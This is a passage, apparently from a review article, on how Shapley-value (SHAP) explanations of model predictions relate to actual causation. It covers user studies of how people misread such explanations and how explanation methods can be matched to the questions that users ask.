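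One repair is to exclude abnormal suppositions. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adds a theory of what normally happens, under which a supposition counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually occurred. This requires someone to rank situations by normality. Chockler and Halpern had already introduced a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations an agent thinks possible. If one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows which, the one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame accounts for uncertainty about the facts, but the responsibility it averages can still depend on abnormal changes.

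Urbaniak and colleagues propose a more general remedy, probabilistic causal impact. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, a factor is a cause if the outcome depends on it when at least one set of facts is held fixed. Their score averages over many such sets and over alternative values of the factor, giving more weight to the more likely ones. It agreed with actual causation in all ten of their checks on an artificial model, and it ranks Alice's gender above her credit. When they stopped holding facts fixed, it ranked her credit first. Users choose the weights, so two users can get different scores for the same event, much as two SHAP users can if they choose different reference distributions.

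Averaging also helps with computation, because a program can estimate an average from a random sample. The sample can, however, miss a rare set of facts that reveals a cause. Checking whether a single value is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, and harder still under the earlier versions. The number of sets to examine doubles with each additional variable. ReX therefore refines only the most promising parts of an image. Bertossi and colleagues allowed a change to at most one other feature, so RESP could not explain 101 of the 1,020 bad credit ratings.

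### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Most of these methods assume that changing one feature doesn't change the others. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption for images, because covering one part of a photograph doesn't alter the remaining pixels. Janzing and colleagues pointed out that it also holds for the numbers entered into a program, but not for the people those numbers describe.

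Suppose the bank's model uses years of employment but not age, and it refuses a 22-year-old who has worked for one year. Age is not a feature, so it has no degree of responsibility for the prediction. Yet if the applicant would have had a longer employment record at 40, their age may well have caused the refusal. A feature can also determine the model's output without causing the refusal, if a loan officer would have refused the application anyway.

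Halpern and Pearl's definition can cover such cases if the variables include the applicant's career and the officer's decision as well as the model's inputs. Someone then has to supply the equations that connect these variables, and Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that many causal mechanisms can fit the same data equally well. A court that wanted to know whether age caused the refusal would need evidence about how age affects careers and how the bank uses its model's predictions.

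## What do readers take a Shapley explanation to mean?

Defenders of Shapley values often say that the scores are correct but people misread them. Experiments can test whether people do misread them, and how. The main early experiments, from 2019 to 2021, involved data scientists, students and lay readers.

### Data scientists and SHAP plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Five participants used SHAP plots, and the other six used plots of a generalised additive model, which show each feature's curve directly. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems,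 and only four people questioned the jump at 38. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw doctored plots that swapped the names of the most and least important features. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it about as ready for deployment. One who saw doctored SHAP plots wrote that the person's education, marriage and full-time job made the high predicted income reasonable.

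Kaur and colleagues also asked what the score axis meant in a plot of a single prediction. Only 5.6% of participants described it accurately, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half didn't understand it, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. These percentages combine the two tools, so they don't show how many SHAP users made this mistake. But SHAP users answered factual questions about their plots less accurately than users of the other tool and found the task more demanding.

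Some participants used the scores well. One SHAP user saw from the plot that marital status was the strongest predictor, which prompted them to question whether a lender should approve married people and not single ones.

### Feeling that one understands

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether lay readers understand SHAP scores as well as they think. They asked 107 people online to imagine lending money to strangers, and showed them a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The researchers then coloured the cells red or blue to show how far each detail had raised or lowered the estimate. Another 40 people did a similar study with a moderator present, but skipped the stage without colours. Everyone rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 several times.

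| Rating given after | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates alone | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the SHAP scores | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict for other requests. The online group got 2.66 right on average and the moderated group 2.85, while guessing would give about 1.86. So participants had learned something, but less than they thought. The online group ended up less sure of their understanding than before they saw any scores.

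The study has no group that took the test without SHAP scores, so it can't show how much the scores helped. A poor test result might also have lowered people's ratings after any other kind of explanation. The study does show that people mistake familiarity with the scores of a few cases for an understanding of the whole model. Other evidence is more favourable. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) cites an experiment, published by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2014, in which explanations of this kind significantly improved people's predictions of a model's output.

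### Observed and suspected misreadings

Critics worry most that people will read a feature's Shapley value as the effect of changing that feature, as a sign that the feature causes the outcome in the world, or as proof that the feature matters. The critics are more confident that these misreadings happen than the direct evidence justifies.

The claim that readers take a Shapley score to show how the prediction would change if the feature changed is mostly an assumption. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. Age has a score of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old, so the doctor concludes that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. That inference is safe only for additive models.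 In one of the paper's examples, the scores of similar patients rise with age, but the prediction for the patient in question falls when only age increases. The doctor's mistake is easy to imagine, but the paper leaves studies of real users to future work.

Chromik and colleagues come closest to observing this misreading. They asked six of the moderated participants to think aloud. Some assumed that a feature such as the number of dependants must always push the risk in the same direction, and they called the model illogical when they found cases that didn't fit. These participants misunderstood the shape of a feature's effect, but six people are too few to show how common that mistake is.

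There is also little evidence that readers mistake Shapley explanations for causal ones. Günther and colleagues say people commonly assume that SHAP reveals real-world relationships, but the works they cite for this are theoretical discussions. One clear example comes from a single SHAP user in Kaur and colleagues' survey, who approved of the model partly because it predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they "are more likely to inherit assets". This person invented a cause to fit the score, then treated the fit as a reason to trust the model.

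The ten studies that Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected provide some evidence that readers take a high Shapley score as proof that a feature matters, since most of the scientists used average scores to choose which features to examine further. None of the three early experiments gave readers a case like those Huang and Marques-Silva describe, in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, so they can't show whether such cases mislead readers.

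But scores affect what people pay attention to. In their second experiment, Weerts and colleagues asked 57 people, mainly graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP, to judge predictions about pupils' mathematics results and explain their reasoning. For one pupil, 8 of the 27 people who saw SHAP scores mentioned higher education, compared with 1 of the 17 who didn't. For another, 4 of the 16 who saw scores mentioned paid mathematics classes, compared with 1 of the 28 who didn't, even though that feature's score was only −0.01. Perhaps people notice a feature simply because it appears in the chart. But the researchers looked only at the largest differences between the groups, so some may be due to chance.

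### Do the scores improve decisions?

Misreading SHAP scores matters less if the scores still improve people's decisions. In their first experiment, Weerts and colleagues showed 102 students ten people whom a model had classified as high earners, and asked which classifications were correct. The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP scores and 61% of the time when they answered again with them. The difference was not significant, and a further test ruled out a true difference of five percentage points or more. The second experiment, which used thirteen features instead of five, also found no significant improvement.

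When the students discussed their answers afterwards, they treated an explanation that made sense as evidence that the prediction was correct. But the explanation of a wrong prediction can also make sense. To catch such an error, a reader needs information about the case that the model lacks.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes a larger and more recent experiment. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets. In each review they saw either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. They didn't know which kind they were seeing. The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a figure above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means higher odds than for the average explanation.

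| Source of the unknown features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| All values equally likely | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Reference distribution (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Distribution given the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
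| Counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cases with a chosen output | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Confidence rose most with the conditional scores, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Higher confidence with unchanged accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but it doesn't prove that analysts accepted more of the model's mistakes.

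The last row also counts against choosing reference inputs to match a contrastive question, because analysts found these explanations among the least clear. But nobody had told the analysts which payments were being used for comparison. Someone who asks why a payment looks more suspicious than an approved one, and knows that the scores compare it with approved payments, might find the explanation much clearer.

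### Can a simplification still help people understand?

A simplified explanation may help readers even if they misunderstand some details. Science depends on idealisations, which are deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, but at ordinary pressures these make so little difference that the law still helps us understand why a heated gas expands.

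The philosopher Emily Sullivan applied this idea to explanations of AI in a 2024 paper on separating idealisation from deceptive explanation. Sullivan argues that an explanation, like much good science, can be false in some respects and still be acceptable if the distortions serve its purpose rather than deceive the user. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations currently fall short of this standard, and suggests remedies.

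An exactly computed SHAP score isn't false, but a bar chart of the scores suggests an idealised picture in which each feature makes its own separate contribution. This picture is accurate for an additive model and close enough for a model with weak interactions. It fails for the two-feature model at (1, 1), where the interaction is as large as the bigger main effect. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law, another idealisation, stops working, but someone looking at a SHAP chart usually can't tell whether the interactions are small.

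*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) calls explanations "leaky" if they hide details that readers need to interpret them correctly. Whether hiding those details does harm depends on what the reader does with the explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports what experts thought of several kinds of explanation that might meet European data protection law. Some found SHAP plots confusing, and two thought they might mislead. But the study also records the view that a customer could use the plots to contest a decision without fully understanding them, because they show where to inquire further. A rough guide is good enough for that purpose, but not for an applicant who will spend a year changing whatever has the most negative score.

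### Training, labels and other explanations

The evidence only partly supports blaming people's misuse of a correct number on their training or the label rather than on the number itself. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately, and those who read them more accurately were less willing to deploy the flawed model. But most respondents still couldn't say what the scores meant, even though all of them had some experience of machine learning and access to a tutorial, so a bank can't expect its customers to do better.

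Adding text to the charts may not be enough either. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) tested SHAP charts with generated text that explained the scores in the context of the case. Lay readers rated these explanations easier to understand than charts alone or charts with generic text, while experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text. But these ratings measured perceived understanding, which Chromik and colleagues had found to be unreliable. The fraud analysts in the larger experiment also saw short plain-language reasons beside every chart, and their accuracy didn't improve.

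Xuan and colleagues tried telling readers what an explanation can't show. They first interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that decides credit card limits. The explanations were SHAP scores, counterfactuals and curves that show how the output changes with one feature. Participants usually read an explanation's contents correctly, but when they needed something it didn't contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, they judged how important a feature was from the shape of its curve. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes.

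The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the current explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both from SHAP scores and from the curves. This is the best evidence here that labelling helps, but the study tested the warning together with a second explanation. It also measured whether people recognised the limits of an explanation, not whether they made better decisions.

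Readers would still need such warnings if counterfactuals replaced SHAP. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a rejected applicant who receives a SHAP list of 100 features, when a counterfactual would have shown that earning $200 more was enough. The counterfactual clearly gives better advice, but the example is invented and doesn't test how people read either explanation. Günther and colleagues suspect that people read too much into counterfactuals as well, for instance assuming that the advice will still hold when they are two years older. They want the provider of any explanation to state which conclusions it supports, so that readers don't have to work this out.

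## How can a method be matched to a question?

Before a provider can state which conclusions an explanation supports, it has to work out which question its method answers. Covert and colleagues make this easier by taking explanation methods apart. Their framework covers methods that hide some of a model's features and record the effect. Three choices determine any such method:

1. Removal: what stands in for the hidden features.
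2. Behaviour: what to measure about the model while they are hidden.
3. Summary: how to condense the measurements for all the groups of features into something a person can read.

The first two choices define the value function. The Shapley value is one option for the third.

### The options

The simplest way to remove features is to replace them with zeros or another default, such as grey pixels. Other methods average the output over many replacements: all possible values with equal weight, values drawn separately for each feature, or values drawn as in the interventional or conditional value function. Image tools may blur the hidden region or fill it with plausible content from a generative model. A method can also avoid replacing features by training a separate model for each group of features, or one model that accepts missing values.

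Two of these techniques remove information only partially. Blurring a photograph leaves large shapes, such as mountains, visible. When LIME explains tabular data, it replaces a value with one that must differ from it, so the replacement still depends on the value it is meant to hide.

The behaviour being explained is often the prediction itself, but it can also be the error of one prediction, the average error over a dataset, or how closely the output matches the model's output with nothing hidden. The choice can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. If an applicant with a high income later defaults, the income may have raised the predicted probability of repayment and so made the prediction less accurate.

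The table gives the three choices for ten of the 26 methods in the framework.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) | All values equally likely | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Kernel SHAP | Interventional | Prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Conditional | Error over the dataset | Shapley value |
| LOCO | Retrain without the feature | Error over the dataset | Remove one feature |
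| Permutation test | Interventional | Error over the dataset | Remove one feature |
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Remove one feature |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Average output when the feature is present |
| LIME for images | Default values | Prediction | Fit a weighted sum |
| L2X | Second model that accepts gaps | Match with the full output | Best set of a fixed size |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurring | Prediction | Small set whose removal lowers the output |

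Any way of removing features can be combined with any model behaviour to be explained and any way of summarising each feature's influence. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, arrange existing methods in a grid of these choices and point out that every empty cell is a possible new method.

### Changing only the summary

The two-feature model shows how much the summary matters. At (1, 1), the expected outputs are v(none) = 3/4, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 5/4 and v(both) = 1. The following scores all come from these four numbers.

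| Summary | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full set | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Add one feature to the empty set | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average output when the feature is present | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | (5/4 + 1)/2 = 9/8 |

The score of x1 is negative, positive or zero depending on the summary, and all three results are correct. The first three rows differ in how they treat the interaction of −1/2 between the features. Adding a feature to the empty set leaves the interaction out, the Shapley value gives each feature half of it, and removing a feature from the full set counts all of it. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pure effect" for a score that leaves interactions out, and "partial effect" and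 "full effect" for scores that include more of them. The last row includes the output the model would give anyway, so it isn't a contribution.

Scoring each feature by removing it alone from the full set also gives every irrelevant feature a zero, as SHAP's critics want, because the other features already guarantee the output. But a relevant feature can score zero too, as both features do in the "1 OR 1" example.

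A summary can also select features instead of scoring them. The smallest set that guarantees the output is {x1}. The framework can produce this answer if we redefine the behaviour as 1 when the model's output equals the prediction and 0 otherwise, then look for the smallest set of known features that brings its average to 1. The average is 1 when x1 is known and 1/2 when only x2 is known. The single feature that gives the highest expected output, however, is x2.

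### The case for conditional removal and Shapley values

Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal, mainly because of an argument from probability theory. Suppose a model predicts repayment from age and employment. It gives 22-year-olds a probability of 0.8 if they have a job and 0.4 if they don't, and half of 22-year-old applicants have a job. Someone who knows only that an applicant is 22 should put the probability of repayment at 0.6, which is what the conditional value function gives. If 90% of all applicants have jobs, the interventional value function gives 0.76, which would be right only if age and employment were unrelated.

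Covert and colleagues prove that for any given distribution of the data, only one way of removing features obeys the rules of probability, and that for the real distribution it is conditional removal. Filling in default values would obey them only if everyone had those values. Conditional removal also connects the scores to information theory. For example, if the model predicts as well as possible, its average error with some features hidden shows how much information the remaining features carry about the outcome.

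The proof assumes that v(S) should be an estimate of the outcome based on the known features. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of removal may suit people studying the model's mechanism instead.

One argument for using the Shapley value as a summary is that it accounts for interactions and divides the whole total among the features. Removing one feature at a time can give every member of a correlated group a score near zero. Banzhaf values, which weight all groups of features equally, don't add up to the total. The set chosen by a feature-selection method depends on settings such as its permitted size, and may include only one of several correlated features. With suitable weights on the groups of features, LIME's weighted sum gives the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value or the effect of adding or removing one feature.

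These are good reasons to call the Shapley value the most complete summary, but a user may need only one of the comparisons it averages. Covert and colleagues themselves say the Shapley value may not always be the best choice, because it is slow to compute and people can find it hard to interpret. They cite psychological research in which people were more satisfied with explanations that named fewer causes.

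### Mill's method of difference

The idea of removing something to find out what it does is much older than machine learning. John Stuart Mill's method of difference compares two situations that are alike in every respect but one. If an event happens in only one of them, the difference between them is its cause or part of its cause. In the imagined version, which psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, one takes away a fact and asks what would have happened.

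Comparing what happens with and without something is straightforward when it can really be absent, like a match in a forest. An applicant always has an age, so the comparison has to use other ages instead. A study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when people imagined a bad event turning out differently, they tended to replace a surprising detail with a more ordinary one. Covert and colleagues take this as support for conditional removal, which gives more weight to likely alternatives. The support is weak, because how people imagine alternatives doesn't show which comparison is right, and they may imagine different ones when they have a different question in mind.

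### Testing 80 combinations

Covert and colleagues compared 80 combinations, 68 of them new, on three datasets. They approximated conditional removal with a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the first one's predictions from inputs with some features missing.

The first test used a model that predicts from 12 features whether someone earns more than $50,000. Covert and colleagues combined six ways of removing features with five ways of summarizing the results, and applied the 30 resulting methods to 256 people. Replacing removed features with default values or with equally likely values produced very different scores from the other kinds of removal. Drawing the replacement values separately or together made almost no difference, perhaps because the features weren't strongly related. Among the summaries, Shapley values were close to Banzhaf values, and the average output when a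 feature is present differed most from the rest.

The second test used images of handwritten digits. Covert and colleagues judged each explanation by deleting pixels in its order of importance and measuring the model's average error as they went. A higher error means that the model needed the pixels the explanation ranked highly. Deleted pixels have to be replaced with something, so they repeated the test with three kinds of replacement. The table gives the results for Shapley values.

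| Removal used in the explanation | Test fills in zeros | Test uses the surrogate | Test uses a model trained with missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Interventional | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Surrogate (conditional) | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

In the first two tests, the explanation that did best was the one that removed pixels the same way the test did, by filling in zeros or by using the surrogate. The third test also favours conditional removal, although it looks neutral, because a model trained with missing pixels learns to infer them from the rest. Shapley values did well overall partly because the tests delete groups of every size, as the Shapley calculation does. So a user can't rely on a benchmark to decide which kind of removal to use, since its designer has already chosen one.

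The third dataset described 510 breast cancer patients. Covert and colleagues ranked 100 genes by how much they helped a model identify the type of tumour, then trained new models on the top gene, the top two and so on up to 20. The surrogate combined with Shapley values gave the lowest average error. This is a fairer test, because a user might want a short list of genes that predicts well. The result supports the combination for that purpose on one small dataset.

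### From questions to methods

The next table matches choices to the questions a person might ask about a prediction. It starts with the question that ordinary SHAP scores answer.

| Question | What replaces the hidden values | What to measure | Summary | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this output differ from the average? | The reference distribution | Output | Shapley value | SHAP |
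| What guarantees this output? | Every possible value | Whether the output stays the same | Smallest set that is enough | Abductive explanation |
| Why this output rather than that one? | Cases with the foil outcome | Output, or whether it is the foil | Shapley value, with its spread across cases | SHAP with chosen reference inputs |
| What happens if a feature moves? | The new value | Output | Change in output | Run the model on both inputs |
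| Which features can be dropped? | Nothing, because the model is refitted | Error on new data | Remove the whole group at once | LOCO for groups |
| What should I change? | Removal doesn't fit | – | – | Search for feasible recourse |
| What caused this? | Removal fits only in part | – | – | A test of actual causation |

Removal doesn't fit recourse because hiding an applicant's income shows that income matters, but not how much would be enough. It can answer only some causal questions. If a model's features are the only variables, removal can find the smallest sets of features that could have changed the output, and from these each feature's degree of responsibility. But it can't show the steps between input and decision, or how age affects a career.

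Even where removing features fits the question, the table doesn't settle every choice. Someone who asks about the average still has to choose between conditional and interventional scores, and someone who asks what happens if income rises has to say whether working hours rise too.

### Stating the question with the score

Pliatsika proposes that every Shapley explanation come with the question it answers. The general form of her "Shapley question" is how certain attributes contribute to a case getting a certain outcome, compared with the expected outcome of certain reference cases. Changing any of these elements changes the question.

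She suggests recording the settings on a card. For the contestant who got "no" at the survival show audition, and whose agent asked why it wasn't "maybe", the card might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended context | The agent wants to know why the contestant didn't get "maybe" |
| Case | A woman with a muscle score of 91 and a height score of 47 |
| Model | A neural network that predicts "no", "maybe" or "yes" |
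| Target | 1 for "maybe", 0 for anything else |
| Reference | People who got "maybe" |
| Attributes | Muscle, height and gender |
| Assumptions | Unknown features drawn regardless of the known ones |
| Other | All reference cases used, not a sample |

With SHAP's default settings, the target would be the model's ordinary output and the reference everyone in the training data. A reader who saw both cards could tell why one explanation ranks muscle first and the other ranks gender first.

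The attributes need a field because users can group features. A doctor might treat the two blood pressure readings as one attribute, since a treatment usually changes both. The last field is for estimation error, which can be large. Pliatsika repeated an example from the SHAP documentation that explains images of digits by comparing them with 100 other images. When she drew a different random 100 images, different pixels looked important.

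Pliatsika argues that complete knowledge of what causes what in the data would settle how to fill in unknown features, but someone would still have to choose the reference population and the outcome to explain. On this view, causal knowledge would not leave only one correct Shapley value, contrary to what some researchers hope.

Sarpong and Commey offer a checklist for researchers who publish scores, including those from methods that don't use Shapley values. Its ten items cover:

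- the model and the output, the definition of the features, and the reference inputs
- the value function, the sampling strategy, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error
- a check that the scores depend on what the model has learned, a measure of accuracy or stability, and the known weaknesses of the method

They fill it in for an invented credit model with 14 features, using exact interventional scores and 1,000 reference records. In the last item, they warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how the scores divide credit. They also claim that there is no sampling error. That is true of the calculation for those 1,000 records, but another 1,000 might give different scores, as happened with Pliatsika's digits.

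The checklist would make studies easier to reproduce and disagreements easier to resolve. If two methods rank features differently, Sarpong and Commey advise checking whether both explain the same output, use the same features and reference inputs, and estimate their scores accurately. The methods really disagree only if all of these conditions hold. But none of the checklist's ten items covers who wants the explanation or why, which is where Pliatsika's card starts.

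A loan applicant would struggle with either document. For such people, Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which state conclusions instead of settings. The provider first proves what holds around a particular explanation, then puts it in plain language. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card tells a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It adds that saving more would not spoil the result, that housing makes no difference, and that opening a checking account or changing jobs might. This is more useful to the applicant than knowing the reference distribution, but it takes more work, and the provider may be able to guarantee little about a complicated model.

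### Who chooses the settings?

Researchers haven't agreed on which settings suit which questions. Pliatsika calls for a standard list and suggests, for example, that a bias audit may need the whole population as its reference, while advice for one person may need similar people. Fumagalli and colleagues observe that existing classifications describe how methods differ but not how to choose one. In their own framework, practitioners decide how much the features' distribution and interactions should influence the scores. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan can't be expected to have a view on either, so someone else has to translate the applicant's question into these settings.

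That lets the translator pick a convenient answer. Suppose x1 in the two-feature model records an applicant's gender, and a bank would rather not draw attention to it. The bank can report the Shapley value, which is 0, instead of the −1/4 from removing gender alone. It could fill in Pliatsika's card truthfully, and the card would show which reference inputs the bank had used but not what other settings it had tried first.

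Pliatsika wants research on which settings are easiest to manipulate. In the meantime, a regulator could require banks to fix their settings before they compute any scores, or could let the person asking choose the comparison. Fixing the settings in advance would prevent a bank from searching for a flattering result in each case, but the bank could still choose one question for all cases because it expects to like the answers.
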